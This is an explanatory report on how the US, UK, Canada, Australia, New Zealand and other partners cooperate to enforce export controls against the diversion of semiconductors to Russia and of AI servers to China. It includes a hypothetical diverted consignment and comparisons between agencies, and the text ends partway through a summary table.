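# Allied export enforcement partnerships against semiconductor diversion

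## Export controls, diversion and the agencies that police them

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have also used them to keep semiconductors, or chips, out of Russian weapons, and the United States has used them to hold back China's work on artificial intelligence. A government can watch its own ports, but once a chip has lawfully left for another country, officers there are best placed to see it shipped onward. Enforcement agencies have therefore formed partnerships. One of these, the Export Enforcement Five (E5), dates from June 2023, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed to coordinate formally, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

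### Rules, licenses and enforcement

Most chips under export control are dual-use goods, which the UK government's *UK strategic export controls* defines as items with both civilian and military applications. Governments publish lists of these goods, and an exporter applies for a license to ship a listed item (Canada and New Zealand call it a permit). Whether a chip is listed depends on its control classification, a number tied to technical performance. Customs forms use a different number, the HS code, which describes only the kind of product.

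A license covers particular goods for a particular buyer. In Canada, according to *Memorandum D19-10-3* from the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), the exporter applies to the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, which assesses the goods against the Export Control List and issues the permit. The exporter then presents the permit to the CBSA, whose officers compare it with the shipment. They hold the goods if, for example, the permit has expired or the crate contains more than the permit allows.

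Control lists can't name every item a weapons factory might want, so governments add catch-all controls. In Britain, an exporter needs a license even for an unlisted item if there is a risk of military use in a country under an arms embargo. This requirement applies only if the exporter knows or suspects the real use, or the government has told the exporter about it, so a catch-all control does little when a buyer lies convincingly.

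Making export control rules, licensing exports under them and enforcing them are separate jobs. In March 2026 the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) gave the cabinet power to add goods to the Export Control List on grounds of economic security, but rule-making alone does not stop shipments. Licensing officials decide on individual applications, so they see only the exporters who apply. Enforcement officials deal with everyone else by opening crates, tracing companies and taking people to court. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does all three jobs for dual-use goods, except taking cases to court. One branch handles rules and licenses, and another handles enforcement. In *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, Matthew Axelrod (2023), then head of the enforcement branch, argued that parallel controls on paper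 were "critically important" but not sufficient, because buyers would go to whichever country enforced its controls least.

### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or place that the exporting country's rules forbid. It usually involves a front company or a transit country, where goods pass through or traders resell them on the way to their real destination. The forbidden step may be a reexport (shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (handover to a new user inside one foreign country), and the United States claims legal authority over both.

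Much lawful trade resembles diversion. A distributor in Germany may lawfully sell American chips to a carmaker in India for use in its cars, even though the chips cross two borders and change hands twice. A sudden rise in chip sales to a small country gives investigators a reason to look, but the cause may be a new factory there.

Purchases by foreign subsidiaries are harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese company owns a firm in Singapore, and that firm buys AI servers and runs them there. The purchase is lawful if the rule only forbids shipment to China, but the seller needs a license if the rule also covers buyers with a Chinese parent. The purchase's legality therefore depends on the rule in force on the day of the sale, and the United States has rewritten its chip rules several times since October 2022. Shipping the servers on to Shenzhen without a license would be diversion under either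 version.

Remote use involves no shipment. A company in Beijing can rent computing time on servers in a Malaysian data center, and an inspector who visits will find every machine at its documented location. A government that objects needs a rule about the service or the customer, since a rule about moving goods does not cover the rental. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank, describes a relevant category of American law, "services controls," which restrict what American companies and citizens may do even where no controlled item is involved, though its example concerns chip manufacturing in China, not cloud computing.

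A restricted chip in a Chinese data center is weak evidence of diversion until someone establishes when and by what route it arrived. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained one of its 2024 models on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the October 2022 controls, and trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023.

### An invented consignment

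In a hypothetical example, a distributor in Ontario buys 10,000 microcontrollers for stock from an American manufacturer at $4 each. Microcontrollers are small processors, and this kind can run a washing machine or a drone. At this first sale, only the manufacturer has much chance of preventing diversion, because it chooses its distributors and can specify in the contract where they may resell. BIS has nothing to approve if the chip needs no license for Canada.

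A trading company in a transit country then orders all 10,000 chips and names an appliance factory as the end user. The distributor's sales staff could ask why a firm registered four months ago wants so many, and the bank could ask why the payment comes from somebody else's account. Global Affairs Canada could refuse a permit, but only if the distributor applies for one, and the distributor will not apply if the chip is not on the control list and the stated use is innocent.

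The crate goes to port and the distributor files an export declaration. The CBSA's Counter Proliferation Operations Section assesses such declarations for risk and refers suspicious ones to the port of exit with a recommendation to intercept, examine or detain the shipment, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024). The officer there checks the goods against the declaration, asks the exporter for more documents if a permit seems necessary, and passes the question to Global Affairs Canada, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. In the invented case, the shipment matches its declaration, since the crate holds microcontrollers and is going to the trading company.

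Customs officers in the transit country see an ordinary import. If an official visited the appliance factory for an end-use check, the manager would say that the factory had ordered nothing, but nobody visits. The trading company relabels the boxes and flies them to an importer in Russia, who supplies a drone plant. The diversion happens on this last leg. The transit country's government can stop the flight if its own law forbids the sale, but otherwise it has no reason to try. American law forbids the reexport, but American officers cannot inspect the boxes there without the host government's permission.

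Once chips have been diverted, investigators can only work backwards. They might start from part numbers in a wrecked drone and, with luck, trace the chips to the trading company that diverted them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can then add that company to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled items, but the owner can register a new company.

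The RCMP (2025), Canada's federal police, charged a Toronto businessman with sanctions offenses after a three-year investigation. According to the radio station 106.9 The X, police allege that he bought electronic components from manufacturers and distributors around the world and shipped them to businesses in Asia, which sent them on to Russia. A legal note on Mondaq identifies the goods as microelectronic parts used in Russia's Orlan-10 drones. Part of the evidence came from international shipping data, which suggests that investigators could see the onward shipments to Russia only after they had happened.

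### Ordinary chips to Russia, AI servers to China

Thousands of distributors could have filled the hypothetical $40,000 order. Because the chips diverted to Russia are cheap, small and bought in enormous numbers by civilian industry, no maker can track each one. The law is fairly simple by comparison. Dozens of governments adopted similar controls on Russia in 2022, and all five E5 countries forbid much the same trade, so a Canadian officer who finds a crate bound for Russia can act under Canadian law.

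The same crate could instead hold AI servers. Each server contains several advanced AI chips, meaning processors above the performance thresholds the United States has set for AI computing (US rules of late 2026 use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI"). One server can cost several times as much as the whole order of microcontrollers. The servers are heavy, have serial numbers, and come from a few makers who generally know their large customers. Inspectors could in principle count them on site.

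The problem here lies more with the law. The United States wrote the controls on AI chips for China largely on its own. Early in the second Trump administration, CSIS found that no allied country had publicly put Chinese AI and semiconductor firms under end-user controls as the United States had, and that none had a meaningful equivalent of the American rule covering foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Both findings mainly concern the European Union and the chip-producing countries of Asia. An officer in a transit country may therefore find a server whose onward sale to China breaks American law but no local law. Better tracking of the hardware would not by itself give that officer grounds to hold it. The hardest of these routes also run through countries outside the E5.

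### Who does what in the five countries

For dual-use goods, the five governments divide the work as follows.

| Country | Licenses | Inspects at the border | Investigates | Prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS | Customs and Border Protection, with BIS | BIS, FBI, Homeland Security Investigations | Department of Justice |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit | Border Force and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) | HMRC | Crown Prosecution Service (England and Wales) |
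| Canada | Global Affairs Canada | CBSA | RCMP, with CBSA support | Public Prosecution Service of Canada |
| Australia | Defence Export Controls (Department of Defence) | Australian Border Force | Australian Border Force, Australian Federal Police | Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions |
| New Zealand | Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade | New Zealand Customs Service | New Zealand Customs Service | New Zealand Customs Service |

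Sanctions enforcement involves additional agencies. In the UK, HMRC handles cases in which goods cross the British border, while the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation handles civil cases in which a British person trades sanctioned goods between other countries (UK government, 2026). The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation would handle the case of a London broker who arranged the last leg of the invented consignment, because the crate never entered Britain. In the United States, the Treasury Department oversees export restrictions that stem from financial sanctions, and the State Department licenses weapons exports.

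As the table shows, an American investigator with a tip may need a border force in one country, a foreign ministry in the next and a tax authority in the third. The agencies also differ considerably in how often they prosecute. HMRC opened 51 criminal investigations in 2024–25, up from 5 in 2021–22, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/03* (2026). It can also accept a payment from the company instead of prosecuting if there is no evidence of deliberate evasion; the Export Control Joint Unit (2025) listed one such settlement of more than £3.2 million. The RCMP (2025) announced the Toronto case as the first prosecution under Canada's Russia regulations, three years after the 2022 measures were added to them. New Zealand's customs service had not prosecuted anyone for an export control offense when RNZ (2024) looked into it.

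Penalties also vary. An individual who exports listed goods without a permit faces up to ten years in prison in Canada or Australia. The maximum in New Zealand is six months, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *How do I use my export permit?*.

### Customs services and outbound goods

In four of the five countries, the first officer able to inspect an outgoing shipment works for a general border or customs service, and even in the United States, BIS relies on one. These services developed around imports, collecting duty on them and searching them for drugs and guns. Axelrod said in 2023 that customs agencies were "understandably" often preoccupied with keeping harmful goods out, and so were sometimes less focused on sensitive technology leaving the country.

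Canadian law also gave border officers stronger powers over imports than over exports. The Canada Border Services Agency's *The Bill* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that officers had broad powers to examine exports, but warehouse operators and certain transporters had to give them access only to imported goods. Most export examinations therefore took place at seaports. The agency wanted to search earlier, in the rail yards and inland warehouses where containers gather, partly because criminals with contacts inside the terminals were removing contraband before officers reached it. Parliament has since passed an act that brings the agency's powers over exports level with those over imports, according to the Government of Canada's *Legislation that strengthens the immigration system and border security receives Royal Assent* (2026). The agency based its case for the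 change on stolen cars and fentanyl, and whether officers use the new access to look for electronics will depend on their instructions.

Even a willing customs officer starts from the exporter's description of the goods. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's notice, a company director in Yorkshire sent thermal-imaging rifle sights to Hong Kong described as "low-value cameras". Border Force seized three at Manchester Airport in February 2022 and five more in April 2023, and a search of the director's home then found evidence of ten more unlicensed shipments. On those figures, Border Force caught a small part of the traffic, even though anyone opening the box could have seen that the description was false. Chips are much harder to check, because two can look alike and share an HS code when only one needs a license.

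Document checks cover more shipments than physical searches, but they rely on the destination the exporter declares. The CBSA's counter-proliferation unit examines more than a million export declarations a year, according to the RCMP. By early 2024 the agency had reviewed over 1,500 shipments bound for Russia, which led to 14 fines, 6 recommended seizures and 8 withdrawals, according to Public Safety Canada. Many of the exporters it had stopped no longer shipped to Russia. The department also warned in its notes that traders were using third countries and false end-user details instead. Diverted shipments would not normally be among those declared for Russia.

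Checking stated end users requires staff. *A Review of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade’s Export Controls* (Smol and Kerr, 2021), an independent study of New Zealand's system, found that a licensing team of three handled about 700 applications a year. The team did not usually verify the end use that exporters declared, which the review judged broadly consistent with practice abroad. The review also called enforcement impractical once goods had left the country. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Strengthening New Zealand’s Export Controls Regime* (2025) conceded that a foreign buyer who breaks a signed promise not to resell faces no penalty that the export controls regime can enforce. The ministry can, however, refuse the next permit application that names that buyer.

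## The Export Enforcement Five and what its members promised

The United States, like New Zealand, is short of staff. BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts in late 2024, against more than 32 million American dual-use exports in 2021, according to Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*. That is roughly 170,000 exports a year for each agent or analyst. Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand already have officers at their own ports, and using their help costs BIS far less than sending Americans.

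### The Ottawa meeting

Delegations from the five countries met in Ottawa in the last week of June 2023. BIS announced the result on 28 June in a press release, BIS's *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023). The name "Export Enforcement Five" does not appear in it; the governments were using that name by September. The release covers four kinds of cooperation, and its wording differs from one to the next:

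- **Exchange of information.** The five "jointly committed" to make it easier to exchange information on export control violations, including trends in illicit procurement methods (the ways buyers disguise a purchase).
- **Joint investigations.** BIS expected the partnership to "foster" these.
- **Coordinated enforcement actions.** BIS expected the partnership to foster these too. Two governments might, for example, move against the same network on the same day.
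- **Work with industry.** The countries "seek to strengthen" their enforcement partnerships with companies.

BIS worded only the first of these as a commitment, and the other three as hopes or aims. Even the commitment is loose, because a government can keep a promise to make exchange easier and still withhold any particular file. BIS wrote the release, and Axelrod is the only official quoted, so it is weak evidence of what the other four governments thought they had agreed to.

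BIS acknowledged that the effort built on existing information sharing, which the partners formalized in Ottawa. Axelrod hoped this would produce more detentions, more penalties and more public naming of "diversionary actors" in each of the five countries. Outsiders can count these outcomes, which makes them a better measure of the partnership than its members' promises.

The release said the five would act against evasion of export controls, "including by restricting Russia's access" to technology for its war, and the word "including" left room for other targets. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie did not expect the initiative to stay limited to Russia and Belarus. They thought it might raise the risks for companies even more than the G7's parallel mechanism for sanctions, because the five have such a close security relationship. They also guessed that agencies might lend each other staff, as the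 American and British financial sanctions offices had begun to do.

Amy McDonnell of the consultancy PwC said that strict enforcement in Australia had always taken "a back seat" to awareness campaigns, and that the new coordination meant this was over, according to the trade publication WorldECR's *Five Eyes enforcement agreement ‘huge for Australian defence sector’* (2023). She also told Australian defense companies to expect scrutiny inside Australia from officials of the other four governments. That goes beyond the BIS release, which gives no officer new powers in another member's territory. Her comments appeared the day after the announcement, so they are only a forecast.

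### The Washington statement

In September 2023 the five issued joint guidance to industry and academia on the components Russia most wanted for its weapons, as WTTL's *"Export Enforcement Five" Joint Guidance Released* reported. Their officials met in Washington on 17 and 18 September 2024 for what they called their second conference. The statement they issued there, which is under 400 words long, is the five governments' main joint account of the group's work.

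The boldest claim in the Export Enforcement Five's (2024) statement is that its members' exchange of information on "mutual targets and technologies of interest" had led to the interception and seizure of goods "assessed as being procured by Russia or Russian front companies". The agencies presumably made that assessment themselves, and a court may not have confirmed it.

The invented consignment of microcontrollers illustrates how this could work. Suppose the trading company had first tried a distributor in Manchester, who found the order odd, refused it and told HMRC. HMRC passes the company's name to Canada. When the Ontario distributor later files an export declaration naming the company, the CBSA holds the crate, even though the papers match the contents. Without the tip, even careful checks in Ontario would have missed it. A trader using a newly registered company would still get through.

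The members also keep each other informed of sanctions designations and Entity List additions. The statement does not specify when they share this information, which affects how useful it is. BIS publishes its Entity List additions, so a foreign agency told on the day of publication learns little that it could not have read for itself. An agency told a week earlier could look for orders already in its ports. The five did not promise to match each other's listings, so a company on the American list may still be free to buy in Australia.

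The last activity listed in the E5's statement is "harmonizing export control lists", though older groups of supplier states already agree on common lists. According to the UK government, Britain amends its own lists to keep them in line with four such groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so allies have good reason to coordinate elsewhere as well. But the statement does not name any item that the five agreed to control together.

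The statement also gives no count of seizures and no date, port, product or company, so a reader cannot look up a single case. It does not mention a budget, a secretariat or the next meeting. Secrecy is a fair reason for leaving out names, since investigations may still be under way, but a weaker reason for leaving out totals. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, and HMRC publishes its seizures every year. A total for the E5 would be harder to compile, because an agency would have to decide whether it would have found a shipment without a partner's help.

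The only "requirement" in the text is that companies "cooperate with relevant authorities". For their own part, the governments recognized a "need for continued dialogue" with industry. Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Aiming to Expand Joint Export Control Investigations* reflected this emphasis on companies, putting the warning to businesses in its first sentence.

A US press release issued the same day goes further than the joint statement. According to BIS's *'Export Enforcement Five' Governments Reaffirm Commitment to Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2024), the five had committed to expand joint investigations that end in penalties, build up each other's capacity and give industry more guidance. Joint investigations do not appear in the joint statement. BIS also wrote that the group's work had formed the foundation for a lasting framework for enforcing export controls "more broadly".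 However, the pledges in the release concern Russia, as does nearly all of the joint statement, apart from a general phrase about global security and non-proliferation. The evidence for a wider mission is therefore an American description of what the group might become.

Figures from the member countries are the only way to check the hopes Axelrod expressed in 2023, and the British figures are mixed. HMRC has opened many more criminal investigations than it did before the invasion of Ukraine. But according to the UK government, HMRC's seizures of strategic goods fell from 266 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 172 in 2025, and courts convicted one company in those three years, over military training equipment for Qatar. The 2025 figure excludes sanctions enforcement, which would include many cases involving Russia, so the decline is weak evidence against the E5, though the seizure figures don't show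 that the partnership worked either.

### What kind of body it is

An enforcement partnership is a standing arrangement in which agencies from several countries help each other enforce their own laws. They share information and sometimes coordinate the timing of their actions. No agency gains powers abroad, and each still answers to its own government and courts.

The E5 is easy to confuse with the Five Eyes, partly because the two have the same five members and BIS used the name "Five Eyes" for the E5 in 2023. The Five Eyes is a partnership of intelligence agencies that grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain on intercepted communications. The E5 brings together officials who enforce export controls, and their work has to end in a detained shipment, a fine or a trial. An intercepted message may give an intelligence agency all the information it needs but be useless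 to a prosecutor who can't reveal it in court.

The Global Export Control Coalition consists of the 39 governments that adopted similar controls on Russia and Belarus from 2022, including all five members of the E5. It aligns their rules, while the E5 exists to catch people who break them. The difference in membership matters for chips because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands belong to the Coalition but not to the E5, and they are home to the companies that make most of the world's advanced chips or the machines for producing them.

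Axelrod said in his 2024 speech that governments had long coordinated export control policy but had never had a multilateral mechanism for enforcement, which is a little too strong. According to the UK government, HMRC, for example, takes part in enforcement experts' meetings in four of the older supplier groups and contributes to the Proliferation Security Initiative, which has brought governments together since 2003 to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. But the expert meetings are mostly for sharing expertise and good practice, so Axelrod's claim is stronger if "mechanism" means a place where agencies work on the same suspects.

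The E5 is an informal arrangement. Neither the Ottawa release nor the Washington statement contains legally binding commitments, and no parliament had to ratify the E5 before it could begin. A treaty would bind its members in law, as the Arms Trade Treaty does for conventional weapons. That treaty had 118 parties at the end of 2025, but most cooperation on export controls is informal. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which tries to limit the spread of missiles, is "politically binding" in the words of the UK government, meaning that a member that breaks its commitments faces diplomatic but not legal consequences. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, is also informal, but it has a permanent secretariat, meets every year and marked its 40th anniversary in 2025. The E5 has no publicly known secretariat, probably more because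 it is new and small than because it lacks a treaty.

### When a member refuses

For example, BIS might learn that a company in Auckland is about to send American microcontrollers to a trader who supplies Russia. If BIS asked the New Zealand Customs Service to hold the shipment, Customs might decline because it had nobody free to open the crate.

BIS cannot demand anything. The published E5 documents set no deadline for a reply, do not require a member to explain a refusal, and create no body to hear complaints. The United States has other options, but none would get the crate opened before the flight leaves. BIS could raise the matter at the next conference, if there is one. Under American law, it could also put the trader on the Entity List or open a case against the Auckland company over the reexport, and American prosecutors could ask for evidence through the ordinary channels for criminal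 cases.

Likewise, if New Zealand asked BIS to investigate a supplier in Texas, BIS could assign its agents to other work, and with only 150 agents it often would.

Officials who refuse a request still need their partners' help the next month, and an agency that never answers may stop receiving tips. The pressure to cooperate is probably stronger on New Zealand, which has few investigators and little data of its own, than on the United States.

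One clear advantage of this looseness is that the five could decide to work on AI chips bound for China without amending anything. The first difficulty would be that each agency would still need a domestic law that the shipment breaks.

### After September 2024

Axelrod gave the latest detailed American description of the E5 on 9 December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. He presented it as one of three new groups for coordinating enforcement, along with one for the G7 and one with Japan and South Korea. The work he described still concerned Russia.

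There is no known public record of a third conference in 2025 or 2026, new joint guidance, or a decision to extend the group's work to AI chips. BIS called the Washington meeting the second "annual" conference, so a third would have been due by late 2025.

American official reporting has moved on from the E5. Each year BIS must tell Congress how consistent other countries' export controls are with American ones. The E5 would fit naturally in that report, but BIS left it out of the narrative for fiscal 2025. It pointed instead to the trade agreements that the Trump administration had been negotiating, several of which require the partner to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement. Such agreements give Washington an obligation it can invoke, which the E5 does not. BIS conceded that gaps remain between American and allied controls, above all for chipmaking equipment.

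The United States has acted on AI chips largely in its own name. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance to industry on preventing their diversion. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation and calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. BIS credits no E5 partner in its summary, which is unsurprising because the alleged route ran through countries outside the group.

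The E5 is also hard to find in recent British reports. In its review of the year to March 2026, the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation, or OTSI (2026), named a different group, the Trade Sanctions Quad, in which Britain meets the European Union, the United States and Japan roughly every quarter. OTSI gave the Quad only as an example, and HMRC would be the more natural British member of the E5. But the UK government's account of HMRC's international work in 2025 does not include the E5 either.

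The same five countries also meet as the Five Country Ministerial, a gathering of home affairs and security ministers. *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (UK government, 2025) lists border security, child sexual exploitation, counter-terrorism and foreign interference as topics of the September 2025 meeting in London. After meeting in Sydney in August 2026, the ministers issued a communiqué that warned of hostile states exploiting supply chains and devoted a section to AI and national security, but did not mention export controls, chips or the E5 (Five Country Ministerial, 2026). The word "diversion" occurs once, in a passage about illicit drugs and the chemicals used to make them. The omission proves little because export licensing is not these ministers' job, but it carries some weight because several of them oversee the border forces that would have to inspect shipments.

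None of this shows that the E5 has lapsed. Investigators can call each other without announcing it, and an administration that wants credit for its own enforcement has little reason to publicize a group its predecessor founded. An informal body can also survive a missed meeting. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members disagreed about who should chair it, but its officials still met in France that May. Individual countries also continue some of the joint work on Russia. In 2025, the British government was still directing exporters to the Common High Priority List, the set of components at the center of the five countries' 2023 guidance.

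## Bilateral agreements and other enforcement groups

BIS and the CBSA had begun a closer bilateral partnership a year before the Ottawa meeting. BIS later signed separate agreements with several other partners and helped set up two more groups, one within the G7 and one with Japan and South Korea. Bilateral agreements are useful because two agencies can agree on terms faster than five, and an investigator looking into a suspicious shipment usually needs help from one particular country.

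### The United States and Canada

On 7 June 2022, Axelrod led an American delegation in a virtual meeting with CBSA officials. In a joint announcement about Russia, the two agencies committed to share information, verify and audit shipments before and after departure, inspect, detain and seize goods, and coordinate their investigations (Canada Border Services Agency, 2022). They used "we will" for all of these commitments, which is firmer than most of the language BIS used for the E5 a year later, but they set no targets or deadlines.

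The agencies had worked together for about a decade by then. According to Axelrod (2023), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement*, the practical changes were quarterly meetings between senior officials and a BIS analyst in Ottawa. Global Affairs Canada and the RCMP also joined the meetings. BIS staff took turns in the Ottawa post from the summer of 2022 while the bureau recruited a full-time analyst. In December 2024, Axelrod reported that BIS had placed an enforcement analyst outside the United States for the first time.

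Conferences help senior officials choose priorities and work out procedures, but they are too infrequent to deal with a shipment that leaves the next day. A lead that turns up at a random time waits an average of six or seven weeks for the next quarterly meeting, or six months for the next annual one. Officials can phone each other between meetings, but the caller still has to find the right person, explain why the question matters and perhaps put it in writing.

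An analyst in the same city speeds up this process. In the hypothetical consignment, a CBSA officer might have a doubt about the trading company that ordered 10,000 microcontrollers, but one too vague to justify a formal request to Washington. The officer could mention it to the analyst, who might find that same morning that the company shares an address with a trader BIS had looked into before. If the law allowed the analyst to share that, the CBSA would have a reason to hold the crate. Daily contact also gives the sender of a tip feedback. An agency that mails a warning may never learn whether the crate held washing-machine parts or drone parts, while a local analyst can find out and send a better warning next time.

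One analyst has limited capacity to monitor trade across the U.S.-Canada border, which averaged about $2.6 billion in goods and services a day in early 2023. A foreign analyst also cannot open a container in Canada. Much of the analyst's value comes from personal relationships, which BIS loses whenever the analyst moves on.

Axelrod cited a success from one of the temporary postings in 2022. With help from American customs officers, BIS and the CBSA's Counter Proliferation Operations Section caught a shipment of drone antennas on an airport tarmac in Alaska before anyone could export it illegally. The antennas carry the signals that tell a drone where to go. Axelrod did not name the exporter or the destination, or say which agency had the first lead. Many cargo planes between North America and Asia refuel in Alaska, so the shipment may have started in either the United States or Canada.

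The stop took place in the United States, where the CBSA has no authority, so Canada presumably contributed information. The case is good evidence that the two agencies could act together within the time a shipment spends at an airport. It gives little indication of how often they did so, and the goods were antennas rather than chips.

Canadian law also helps. Canada has restricted shipments of US-origin goods to Iran since 1997, so a Canadian officer who finds American parts on their way to Tehran can hold them under Canadian regulations. Officers in many transit countries would not have that power. A trader can still lie about the destination, so Axelrod went too far in concluding that diverters could not get around either country's rules by shipping through the other.

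### The EU's anti-fraud office and four governments

In December 2022 the United States and the European Union agreed to work together more closely on enforcement, and then tried out exchanging information on Russian diversion tactics. By December 2024, according to Axelrod, BIS had signed its first bilateral enforcement agreements with the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) and the governments of Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. He described all five in one sentence, as a way "to facilitate law enforcement cooperation and information sharing".

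OLAF is a slightly odd partner for BIS because it investigates fraud against the EU budget, including evasion of customs duties, and a chip diverted from Rotterdam to Moscow may not cost that budget anything. OLAF does not license exports, and it passes its findings to national authorities because it cannot prosecute anyone itself. Its *Administrative Cooperation Arrangement*, a draft template from about 2014, gives the purpose of such agreements as protecting the EU's financial interests and makes cooperation subject to available resources.

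The agreement with BIS seems to go further than the template. *OLAF Signs Arrangements with US Authorities* (Wahl, 2023) says that it covers customs fraud, "in particular regarding trade in prohibited or restricted goods", and provides for sharing strategic information and risk analysis and helping with investigations. OLAF can look across the customs data of many countries. If a trader splits an order between ports in Belgium, Poland and Italy, each customs service may see a small and unremarkable shipment, and OLAF is better placed to notice that the shipments belong together.

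Wahl reported that OLAF's director-general signed this agreement on 20 March 2023, while OLAF (2023), in its list of such arrangements, gives 14 March. No text appears to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether either side must answer a request, whether BIS may use what it receives to put a European company on the Entity List, or whose restrictions the agreement covers. If "restricted goods" means goods restricted under EU law, the agreement may be of little use against AI servers on their way to a Chinese firm that only the United States has blacklisted.

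An agreement of this kind describes channels and procedures and need not name suspects. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has published a comparable one, a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs on sharing information to enforce sanctions. Because it covers sanctions, it cannot substitute for the separate agreement BIS signed with Switzerland, but it shows that two governments can make such terms public.

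### The G7 sub-group

The G7 countries set up a Sub-Working Group on Export Control Enforcement in 2023. Its members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, plus the European Commission. Axelrod described it as a place to share information and operational results, discuss analysts' findings, and compare enforcement methods. He named the participating governments but not the agencies that represent them. In 2024 the group's members published joint guidance for industry on evasion of the export controls on Russia.

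The Commission's seat is of limited value for enforcement because the Commission drafts and coordinates EU export control law, but national authorities enforce it. French, German and Italian officials can speak for their own customs services and prosecutors. The other 24 member states are represented only by the Commission, which cannot order a search in any of them.

The G7 as a whole is still working on sanctions against Russia. In FCDO's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026), which the British foreign ministry published that November, the ministers reaffirmed that their countries would coordinate sanctions closely and condemned China for supplying dual-use components that keep the war going. The practical measures in the passage on Ukraine concern the ships, insurers, oil traders and other intermediaries behind Russia's oil exports, and the passage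 does not mention the enforcement sub-group.

Individual members have kept adding names to their lists. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) reported in its slides on economic security policy, *経済安全保障政策を巡る最近の動向* (2026), that Japan had tightened its sanctions in January and September 2025 as part of its work with the G7. It banned exports to another 24 Russian organizations and to 40 in third countries. The third-country listings are more relevant to diversion, because the middlemen are usually organizations outside Russia. METI did not attribute any of the listings to information from the sub-group.

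### The network with Japan and South Korea

The third group was the first of the three to bring together countries that produce advanced chips or the machines to make them, and it was concerned with technology theft as well as Russia. It grew out of the Camp David summit in August 2023, where the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea agreed to connect their investigators. The United States already had a model in the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments had founded that February. Its local teams combine prosecutors and agents from several agencies, and its priorities include advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. By late 2024, the strike force had publicly charged 25 criminal cases.

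The three countries launched the Disruptive Technology Protection Network in Washington on 25 April 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Departments Of Justice And Commerce Launch The Disruptive Technology Protection Network* (2024) lists the agencies that attended:

- **United States:** the Justice and Commerce Departments, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service.
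- **Japan:** the National Police Agency, METI, and the customs bureau of the Ministry of Finance.
- **South Korea:** the Office of the President, the trade, justice and foreign ministries, and the Customs Service.

This is a wider range of agencies than in the US–Canada arrangement, which began between an export control bureau and a border agency. A South Korean case might start with a customs record, depend on a licensing question that only the trade ministry can answer, and end with a prosecutor. Customs, the trade ministry and prosecutors all took part. The delegates compared recent cases, explained their legal powers and signed two memoranda of intent on cooperation and information sharing. Such memoranda record the signatories' plans and normally create no legal duty.

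The three governments described the meeting a little differently. In *Japan-U.S.-ROK Export Control Enforcement Meeting Held* (2024), Japan's METI presented it as an export control meeting under the network. South Korea's trade ministry listed technology protection alongside export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan*. The difference affects what investigators look for. An engineer who memorizes a memory-chip process and takes a job in China has leaked technology without shipping anything, so customs officers will not catch it. South Korea's presidential office convened a task force on such leaks in November 2024. That meeting was mainly about industrial espionage and faster investigations, but new initiatives within the network were also on the agenda, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea launches joint task force to stop tech leaks* (2024).

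Senior export control officials from the same three countries also met in Tokyo in February 2024 to work on aligning their controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout On The Trilateral United States-Japan-Republic Of Korea Convening* (2024).

Axelrod said in December 2024 that the network's teams had met regularly, most recently the week before. There is no known public record of a meeting since then. Officials and company experts from the three countries held workshops in Seoul and Tokyo in September 2025, but *Trilateral Quantum Cooperation* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes them as discussions of security in the quantum industry. The network's launch announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Protection Network Summit*, is now in the department's web archive. The archive holds old press releases,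 so this is no sign that the network has ended.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Members | Agencies | Main target | Published output | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Canada | United States, Canada | BIS and CBSA, with Global Affairs Canada and the RCMP | Russia at first; also Iran | Joint commitment, June 2022 | Analyst in Ottawa, December 2024 |
| BIS–OLAF | United States, EU anti-fraud office | Export enforcement bureau, fraud investigators | Customs fraud, including restricted goods | Summary of contents; no known text | Signing, March 2023 |
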